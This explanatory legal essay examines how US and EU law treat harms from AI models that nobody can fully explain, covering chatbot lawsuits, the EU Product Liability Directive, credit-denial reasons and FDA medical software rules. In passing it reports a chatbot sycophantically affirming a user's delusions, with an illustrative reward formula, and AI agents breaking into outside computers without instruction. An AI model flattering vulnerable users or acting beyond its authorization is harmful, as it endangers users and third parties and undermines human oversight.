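Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. His order did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or was defective. In May, lawyers still treated the main legal questions as open, and OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new private suits that the lawyers expected to join the proceeding.

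OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to halt a related federal wrongful death suit because of the California proceeding, but he refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He reasoned that the risks OpenAI knew about may have been different for users who harm themselves and users who harm others. That difference matters for failure to warn, but it does not settle whether the design was defective.

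### The "no pinpointable programming" argument

*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the usual design-defect analysis may not fit language models because no particular output is directly linked to particular programming. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) makes the same point, using the phrase "pinpointable programming".

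Both are commentaries by lawyers, not rulings. The first supports the argument with an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". He was arguing for more interpretability research, not for protection from lawsuits.

A defence lawyer could argue that nobody planned the sentence that did the harm, and that nobody can find the weights that produced it and replace them with safer ones. The lawyer could conclude that the injured person cannot name a faulty choice or show that a different choice would have prevented the sentence.

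The argument is right about individual sentences, but a court could also call other things a design. Although OpenAI did not write each reply, its engineers decided what to reward in training, when to release the model and which safeguards to put around it. A court can judge those decisions without reading the weights, and some legal scholars think it should focus on them.

Take sycophancy. Developers commonly train a chatbot by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a company uses the score

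R = q + λa,

where q is a reply's quality as judged by experts, a is how much users like it, and λ is how much the company lets their liking count. A user announces that his family is plotting against him. A reply that gently questions this has q = 0.8 and a = 0.4. A reply that agrees with him has q = 0.5 and a = 0.9. If λ is 0.2, the questioning reply wins by 0.88 to 0.68. If λ is 1, the agreeing reply wins by 1.4 to 1.2. The two are equal when λ is 0.6.

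These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated. But somebody chose λ, probably after a discussion recorded in emails. The company therefore knows what it rewarded, even if it doesn't know which weights encode the flattery. A jury can consider whether λ was too high, just as it can consider Ford's 65 mph rule.

The plaintiff still has to connect that choice to the injury. An expert could take the conversation up to the dangerous reply and run the next step 1,000 times on the released model and 1,000 times on a version trained with a lower λ. If the first gives a dangerous reply 60 times and the second only 6 times, the lower setting would have prevented about

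(60 − 6)/60 = 90%

of those replies. It is then more likely than not that the higher λ was responsible for this one. Some American courts accept similar reasoning when a chemical raises the rate of a disease, even though nobody can say which molecule made the plaintiff ill.

This test works best for a single reply. Shamblin used ChatGPT for months, and different answers at the start would have changed what he wrote later, so no replay can reproduce the whole relationship. Training a second version of a large model just for a trial would also be expensive, although the company may have kept earlier versions that could serve as a comparison. These difficulties for plaintiffs come partly from opacity, because an expert who could read the model might not need the experiment.

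Missing safeguards are easier to argue about. A separate program can monitor the conversation and end it, or show a crisis line, whatever the reason for the model's reply. The main question is then how often the program would interrupt people who are in no danger, such as a novelist or a grieving widow. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum. Wrongly interrupting 0.1% of them each week would affect more than 700,000 people. The harm is small if they see a phone number, and much larger if the program calls the police. Either way, the jury would make an ordinary risk-utility comparison.

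Companies may have another reason to be careful about arguing that nobody chose a chatbot's words, since this would make it harder to claim that the output is speech. Character Technologies also claimed its users had a constitutional right to receive the characters' words. Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She relied on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves decisions to a language model has made any expressive choice itself.

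### Do any complaints call opacity a defect?

Some suits come close to alleging that opacity itself is a defect. In the California cases, the plaintiffs say in their memorandum that ChatGPT often misses signs of distress and that this leads to "unpredictable" and harmful outputs. But the alleged defect there is the failure to notice distress, and unpredictability is one of its results.

The complaint in Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation goes further, listing "unpredictable failure modes" among ChatGPT's inherent hazards, with false citations and made-up data as examples, according to Rinkerman's summary. Vandana Joshi sued in Florida in May 2026 over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which Tiru Chabba was killed. Her product liability suit includes a claim for defective design, so a court could in principle rule on whether unpredictability makes a product defective.

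Joshi's suit is a poor case for deciding that question. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him useful information about weapons and about when the campus would be busiest, and it does not involve false citations. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument concerns whether OpenAI could predict a customer's behavior rather than its model's.

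Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states the objection to opacity most plainly. The group and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco in November 2026. They call the companies' most advanced models "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argue that the companies therefore cannot protect the public from them. They cite a series of 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers without human instruction.

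Opacity itself is close to being the alleged wrong in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit, but the Fund is suing under California's law on unfair business practices, not product liability. Because it wants a court order restraining the companies rather than compensation, it does not have to show that opacity caused a particular person's injury. It does have to persuade a judge that selling a model nobody fully understands is an unlawful or unfair practice, which would be a large step for a single court to take against most of an industry.

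The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 chose a safer theory. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Opacity could support that charge, since a company that cannot predict how its model will behave has less basis for calling it trustworthy. The fault would then be in the advertising, and OpenAI could correct it by making more modest claims.

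No court is known to have held a chatbot defective because nobody could explain or predict it.

### The AI LEAD Act and later Senate proposals

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. Berbari and Laws report that it would classify AI systems, including standalone software, as products, which would end the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court.

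The bill's main design clause, which Rinkerman reproduces, makes a developer liable if it failed to use reasonable care in designing the product and this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. The clause is close to ordinary negligence, although the bill is described as a product liability law. A lawyer could argue that a careful developer would have chosen a more readable model, or would not have released one it could not explain. The lawyer would then face the same causation problem as the relatives in Tempe.

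A separate clause covers a product sold in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. Opacity might count as a condition, and since every copy of the model has it, it was present at the time of sale. But because an opaque model can be harmless, the plaintiff would still have to show that opacity made the product unreasonably dangerous.

The bill would also let states keep or pass stronger protections that fit its principles, one of which is "transparency". A state could use that clause to defend a law requiring explanations. But "transparency" might equally mean disclosing documents and test results, which would reduce secrecy without making the model any less opaque.

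Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. In autumn 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. They were concerned about misuse and the damage it does, and a company could be liable for that damage whether or not it understood its model.

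## The European Product Liability Directive: when complexity leads to a presumption of defect

American lawyers still argue over whether a chatbot is a product. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has largely settled the question by listing software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine, on a phone or on the maker's servers. Makers are liable for defects even if they were careful. When the technology is too complex for an injured person to prove a defect, a court must sometimes presume one.

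The Product Liability Directive requires EU member states to change their own laws by December 9, 2026. It covers products that first go on the market or into use after December 8 of that year. The original text read "after 9 December", so a product launched on the 9th would have fallen under neither the new directive nor its 1985 predecessor. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Many states will miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Around August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany followed in October, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports, but on December 4 the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A directive binds governments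 rather than companies, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline will have to sue under its old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What counts as a defect in Europe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, except that a court asks what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than ordinary users actually expect. The court must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed in Article 7, such as the product's design, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. The list does not include whether anyone can explain the product's behavior. A lawyer could raise the product's opacity as part of its design, but would still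 have to say how it makes the product less safe.

A claimant could not prove a defect just by pointing to a competing model that is easier to interpret, because under Article 7 a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. But unlike injured people in many American states, the claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

Recital 32 comes closest to treating opacity as a defect. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the Directive that explain its articles. Under this one, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behavior that causes harm. If a delivery robot learns from its surroundings and starts cutting across cycle lanes, its maker can't use the excuse that nobody programmed it to. But the recital is about products that learn after sale, and most of today's networks have fixed weights by the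 time they are sold. It also removes an excuse without creating a new kind of defect, and a recital can guide how a court reads the articles but cannot add to them.

Under another recital, software is a product but information is not, so the directive doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. OpenAI could argue that a reply from ChatGPT is information too. The injured person would answer that the reply is what the software does, and that the directive covers damage software causes "through its execution". The second argument seems better, since ChatGPT generates its replies, while e-book software only displays words an author chose, but no court has yet had to decide.

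### One injury, taken through Article 10

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then lists situations in which a court presumes one or more of these.

In January 2027 a company starts selling an infusion pump to hospitals. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar, and a trained network sets the insulin dose. In March a hospital in Leipzig connects the pump to a woman with diabetes and kidney disease. One night the pump gives her 8 units of insulin. Her blood sugar falls too far, and she has a seizure and breaks her shoulder. The doctors who later review the record would have given about 5 units, though one thinks 7 would have been defensible.

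She sues the maker and asks for its evidence. Article 9 requires only enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the hospital's records provide them. The court orders the maker to hand over the pump's log, the model and the test results, with measures to protect trade secrets. It can also order the maker to present the material in a form she can understand. If the maker hid its test results, the court would presume that the pump was defective.

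This maker hands over all the evidence it has. It has no explanation of why the network output 8 units, and it doesn't have to produce one, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under the recitals, a company may have to create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The presumption for withheld evidence therefore applies when a maker conceals evidence, but not merely because its model is opaque.

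The court would also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, a rule much like the American malfunction doctrine. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose of 80 units would probably qualify as an obvious malfunction, but 8 units is too close to what a doctor might have ordered.

That leaves Article 10(4), which is meant for complex cases. To rely on it, the woman must face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, and she must show that the defect or the link is likely.

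Opacity helps the claimant argue that proving her case is excessively difficult. Recital 48 cites machine learning as an example of complex technology. Its example of a complex causal link is one that she could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she doesn't have to prove it or explain what makes the network so hard to understand.

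For the second condition, her expert runs the model on 500 nights of data from the maker's own trials, all from patients with kidney disease, who clear insulin slowly. The model sets a dangerously high dose on 30 of those nights. The paper chart that nurses used before would have done so on 10. Patients are surely entitled to expect a new pump to be no worse than the chart, so the pump is probably defective for people like her. As for whether the defect caused her injury, the pump's 30 overdoses are 20 more than the chart's, so there is about a two-in-three chance that she would have been safe with the chart.

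In an ordinary German case this might not be enough, because the judge has to be convinced that a fact is true, and a one-in-three chance of being wrong is a serious doubt. Under Article 10(4) the link only has to be likely, so the court presumes the link, and the maker loses unless it rebuts the presumption.

One good reply for the maker is that the claimant's difficulties were not excessive, since her expert has just tested the pump without reading the model's weights. Every test that helps her show a likely defect also suggests that she could have proved one. The directive doesn't define how much time or money is excessive. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording, according to Reed Smith, although the directive doesn't expressly allow states to change this threshold.

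The maker can also respond with data from a larger trial. If kidney patients used the pump for 10,000 nights and received dangerous doses on only 2% of those nights, a court might well conclude that the woman's 500 nights were unrepresentative. A low error rate among all patients would be less persuasive, because Article 7 requires the court to consider the needs of the people the product is for, and the maker sold this pump for kidney patients too.

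At this stage opacity begins to hurt the maker, which has no written dosing rule that a doctor could defend in court.

### Why opacity is not enough

Suppose the expert had found 10 dangerous nights instead of 30. The network would be just as unreadable and the woman's difficulties just as great, but the pump would be no worse than the chart. Her claim would fail because she would have no good evidence that the pump was defective, and opacity can satisfy only the first of the two conditions in Article 10(4).

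Opacity also matters little when the evidence is overwhelming. If the pump had overdosed patients on 200 of the 500 nights, she could prove the defect without any presumption. Opacity changes the outcome only when the evidence makes a defect likely but falls short of ordinary proof.

The number of cases that lie in between depends on the country. The recital assumes that national courts often require a high degree of probability, as German courts do. In Ireland, a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not. If "likely" in Article 10(4) also means more likely than not, the provision gives an Irish claimant almost no help. The directive doesn't define the word, so the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to define it.

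*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes two ways of shifting the burden of proof to AI companies: presumptions they can rebut, and rules that treat AI as defective in itself. The directive contains only the first. According to Recital 48, the aim is to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

Although a presumption cannot produce an explanation that nobody has, it can encourage a company to gather other evidence. The 10,000-night trial would make the pump's maker much safer in court, and the maker has to run it before anyone sues, or at least before the judge decides. This is an advantage over a rule that makes the company pay for every unexplained accident, which would cost a careful tester as much as a careless one.

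### The defense that nobody could have known

Under Article 11, a maker can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense initially seems ideal for the maker of an opaque model, since even the best experts could not have found the dosing error by reading the weights.

But the defense fails if anyone could have discovered the defect by another method, and here a test on 500 nights was enough. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. The defense is stronger for a rare error that no reasonable number of tests would reveal, such as one that occurs only with a certain combination of kidney disease, fever and a particular antibiotic. The least predictable errors are therefore the easiest to excuse, which is odd, but the defense has always worked that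 way for drugs with rare side effects.

For software, the relevant period continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which it does while it can still send updates. If researchers publish a method in 2028 that would reveal the pump's weakness, the manufacturer may no longer be able to say in 2029 that nobody could have found it. Progress in interpretability could therefore make companies liable for older models that they can still update.

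States may remove the defense under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead people to sue in whichever country favors them most.

### Could an unreadable model break a safety rule?

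Under Article 10(2)(b), a court also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant doesn't have to show that a defect is likely. If readability were such a requirement, a model's opacity could itself trigger the presumption.

Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closest to such a requirement. The article, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces, applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and AI in many medical devices. Makers must design these systems to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks.

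A claimant could argue that a hospital cannot interpret "8 units" without knowing the reason for it. The recitals to the product liability directive offer some support, because under them a product that lacks legally required logging equipment is presumed defective. Like a missing explanation, a missing log doesn't injure anyone, so a duty to provide information can evidently count as a safety requirement.

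The difficulty is the word "interpret", since a nurse can interpret a thermometer without knowing how it works. The pump's maker could argue that it told the hospital what the number means, how often it is wrong and when to call a doctor, and that the hospital needs nothing more to use the pump appropriately. If Article 13 required a full explanation of every output, it would ban most deep networks from high-risk uses, and the AI Act contains no such ban. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable", which suggests that its drafters expected some systems to have none.

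So an opaque model probably doesn't breach Article 13 just by being opaque. A breach is more likely if the maker leaves users unable to recognize a bad output, for instance by not telling them that the pump was less accurate for kidney patients. A court could then presume a defect, but the fault would lie in the instructions, and the maker could correct it without making the network easier to interpret.

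The woman would also face the causation problem again. If the pump acted on its own with no nurse present, better information on the screen would have changed nothing. Article 10(3) presumes causation when a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, but it's hard to say that a missing explanation typically causes seizures. Her case would be much stronger if the pump had proposed the dose and a nurse had approved it.

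In any case, Article 13 would take effect too late to help her. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For nearly 20 months, courts will apply the new liability rules to medical AI but will be unable to presume a defect from a breach of Article 13.

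### What industry fears

The German parliament heard both sides in April 2026 (*Wortprotokoll der 31*, 2026). Julian Kulaga, of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, worried that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to obtain a company's trade secrets, such as its algorithms and source code. Under the bill, a claimant who misused a secret faced a fine of up to €100,000 or up to a year in detention, but Kulaga pointed out that how well this deters misuse depends on what the secret is worth. A network's weights can be worth far more than €100,000. However, the directive also lets courts restrict who sees the documents and who attends the hearing.

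Rupert Bellinghausen, speaking for the German Bar Association, objected to the presumptions. He has defended companies in product cases for 30 years. He said that if an artificial hip fails in a patient who runs marathons, the maker will find it very hard to show that the hip was sound. He feared that companies would settle weak claims, as he thinks they do in the United States, and that insurance costs and prices would rise. BDI (2026), the federation of German industry, also warned of abusive lawsuits and asked for a narrow reading of the new rules.

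Whether they are right depends on how strictly courts apply the requirement that a defect be likely. A runner who shows only that the hip broke has not met it, since the running may explain the break equally well. If judges accepted a product's complexity in place of evidence that it was defective, Bellinghausen's fear would be justified, and makers of opaque models would suffer most because they are least able to rebut the presumption. For AI, though, he supported making proof easier because consumers cannot look inside it.

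Consumer groups welcomed the bill. Gabriele Bernhardt, of the consumer center in Baden-Württemberg, was mainly concerned about foreign makers that nobody can find or sue. She also wanted injured people to benefit from what market surveillance authorities already know. For an opaque product, that information could be more useful than access to the weights, because an authority that has received 40 reports about the same pump can show a pattern that one patient cannot. The directive's recitals offer a broader reply to industry, which is that manufacturers know far more about how a product works than the people they injure. Manufacturers do have that advantage with test results and complaints, but less so with why the network produced a particular output.

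### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims against both the makers and users of AI. Opacity makes the link between a company's fault and the AI's output the hardest step to prove. Under the directive, a court could have presumed this link if the claimant proved that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, and if it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

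The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Fault-based claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules. This matters most for harms that the product liability directive leaves out. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone who loses a job offer because of an unreadable hiring model cannot use Article 10.

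Some politicians want to revive the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules after AI agents reached external organizations during testing. The product liability directive would be little help to those organizations, since it compensates only natural persons and covers only products placed on the market or put into service.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and called for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mostly covers what companies must do and what regulators can fine them for, and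 a fine doesn't compensate the person who was hurt.

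## Credit and clinical software: rules that require reasons

The European product liability directive does not help someone denied a loan because of an opaque model. But lenders in both Europe and the United States must explain their decisions to rejected applicants, and may break the law if they cannot. Under American rules, medical software loses an exemption from regulation if a doctor cannot check the basis of its advice, even if the advice is good.

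### The duty to tell applicants why

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating based on race, religion, sex and several other traits. It also requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants who knew the reasons could correct a mistake or improve their credit.

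Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender can't tell an applicant only that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the letter to name the factors that the lender actually scored, without omitting a principal one. If the age of her car counted against her, the letter must include "age of automobile", even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

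Some lenders use models that make the reasons for a credit decision hard or impossible to identify. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said lenders could not use such a model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defense.

This is closer to a ban on opacity than anything in product liability law. An applicant who would certainly have defaulted is still entitled to reasons, and under the Act a lender that breaks the rules can owe up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of any actual loss. However, a lender could keep an unreadable model if it had some other way to find accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB mentioned methods that estimate the reasons after the decision. It warned that these methods only approximate the model,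 and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 guidance on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. On the same day it withdrew a circular on whether lenders using AI could rely on a sample checklist of reasons when none of those reasons applied (CFPB, 2023).

The withdrawal covered 67 documents and is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific reasons and contain no exception for complex models. Under an appendix to the regulation, ticking the closest reason on the checklist is still not enough if it isn't the real one.

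A lender that argues today that its model is too complex to explain would therefore have little support beyond the CFPB's reversal. Applicants have lost a clear statement from the regulator, which is probably also less likely to enforce the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the 67 withdrawn documents in court (NCLC 2025). Lawyers can repeat the CFPB's reasoning, though a judge may ask why the agency no longer stands behind it.

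The CFPB has since cut back other parts of Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two groups sued in October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three protections. These appear to be the ones in a November 2025 CFPB proposal, which dealt with unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programs. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons.

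Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. A list of data will help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's bankruptcy, but it will be much less useful to one who finds that all 300 entries are correct and wants to know which of them mattered.

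### One refusal, several sets of reasons

Lenders call the reasons in these letters reason codes. They are easiest to compute from an old-fashioned scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. If an applicant's total is too low, the CFPB's commentary allows the lender to compare her points on each factor with those of people who just passed, or with those of all applicants. Either way, the main reason is the factor on which she falls furthest behind.

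| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| Recent loan applications | 25 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 15 |

The applicant's main problem is her card balances if she is compared with people who barely passed, but her short credit history if she is compared with everyone. The bank may send her a letter giving either reason, even though anyone can read the whole scorecard.

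A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the bank has to experiment. Suppose the bank requires a score of 640 and replaces the scorecard with a network that gives an average applicant 700 and this applicant 565. The bank's software starts with the average applicant's values, replaces some of them with this applicant's, and records how many points the score drops. Using only her balances lowers the score by 20 points, and using only her short history lowers it by 10. Using both lowers it by 90, because the network subtracts much more for high balances when the history is short. Her recent applications lower the score by another 45 whichever other values are replaced, which brings the total to 135.

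If the bank ranks the factors by how many points each one takes away by itself, recent applications come first with 45, followed by balances with 20 and history with 10.

It could instead start with her real application and replace one value at a time with the average. Average balances would raise her score by 80 points, an average history by 70, and an average number of recent applications by 45, so recent applications now rank last.

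A popular compromise uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software adds her factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each costs when it joins:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of factors already added and v is the number of points they cost together. Her balances cost 20 points in the orders where they come before her history and 80 where they come after it, so they get 50. Her history gets 40 by the same reasoning, and her applications get 45. The three values add up to the 135 points she lost.

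A letter with two reasons would thus leave out either her short history or her recent applications, depending on the method. If the letter lists recent applications first, she may wait a year for them to drop off her record and apply again, but that would only raise her score to 610. Paying her balances down to the average would raise it to 645, and she would get the loan.

None of these methods is wrong, because there is no single correct way to divide an effect that two factors produce together. A readable formula with the same interaction would produce the same disagreement, so opacity is not the cause.

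Opacity makes it harder to notice when a method of explaining the network's decisions is wrong. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations (2³⁰), so the software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. It may also generate impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the network's scores for them mean little. Some lenders fit a simple model to the network's decisions and take the reasons from that. The simple model may match the network for most applicants but not for the one being given the reasons.

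The bank can catch many of these errors by changing the factor named in the letter and running the network again. It's less clear whether this check satisfies Regulation B. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard comparisons, but the network has no points to compare, so this test is hard to apply.

### What Europe's highest court wants explained

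In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets.

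In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The description must be clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

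The court also held that a company can't meet this duty by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to help her contest the decision.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the previous example could write, "With average card balances, you would have scored 645 and passed." That is more useful than the American letter, which may list only "card balances" as the reason. But the bank can produce this statement by running the network twice, without making the network any easier to understand. The bank can also choose among several true statements of this kind. For example, the applicant would also have passed with her present balances if her history and recent applications had been average, although she can't do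 much about the length of her history.

The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Like other forms of disclosure, this procedure can remedy secrecy, but it cannot make an opaque model understandable.

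The GDPR also lets people claim compensation, but only for damage that the breach caused. A customer who would have been refused anyway may find it hard to show that the missing explanation harmed her.

### Advice that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review many medical devices before they can be sold in the United States. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as records and published studies, and support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

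The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, describes what such a review requires. The maker should tell professionals which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how it was developed and tested. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient. All this should be in plain language, however complex or secret the software is.

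One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, give enough detail about the data used for development and validation, or show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

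The maker could fix the first two problems with a better leaflet, because it already has the information and is withholding it. Opacity is a serious obstacle only to naming the influential variables, and the maker could try to identify those with Shapley values or a similar method, much as a bank does. In another of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments, which could be an ordinary database search, fails partly because its maker does not provide the full reports of the studies behind it.

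A trained model does not automatically lose the exemption, either. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a maker may summarize for professionals. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more of a black box the software is, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

The FDA can regulate even a readable program if the decision is urgent. A sepsis alarm might follow one simple rule about temperature and heart rate, but the FDA would still regulate it because a nurse has no time to check the basis of an alarm. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and cites a 2004 paper by Missy Cummings, who was later an expert witness against Tesla in Benavides. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has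 not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

The condition thus depends on what a professional can do with the advice. A maker whose software fails it may still sell the software after meeting the rules for devices, and the FDA chooses not to enforce those rules for some low-risk software. Under the law, missing reasons are grounds for closer scrutiny but don't prove that the product is bad.

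### Opaque scans and malpractice claims

Software that analyzes medical images is a device even if its results can be explained, so its maker can't gain an exemption by making it explainable. The FDA mainly wants evidence that these products work. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and about 90% of those without it. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology.

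The FDA's review does not usually protect the maker from lawsuits. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Most AI imaging products take an easier route, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), patients can generally still sue over the design of products that took this route.

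Legal scholars have written more about doctors than about makers. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a doctor is safest following standard care, whatever the software recommends. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes much of its value. Ordinary people may be more forgiving. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected AI advice to give unusual care were not similarly protected.

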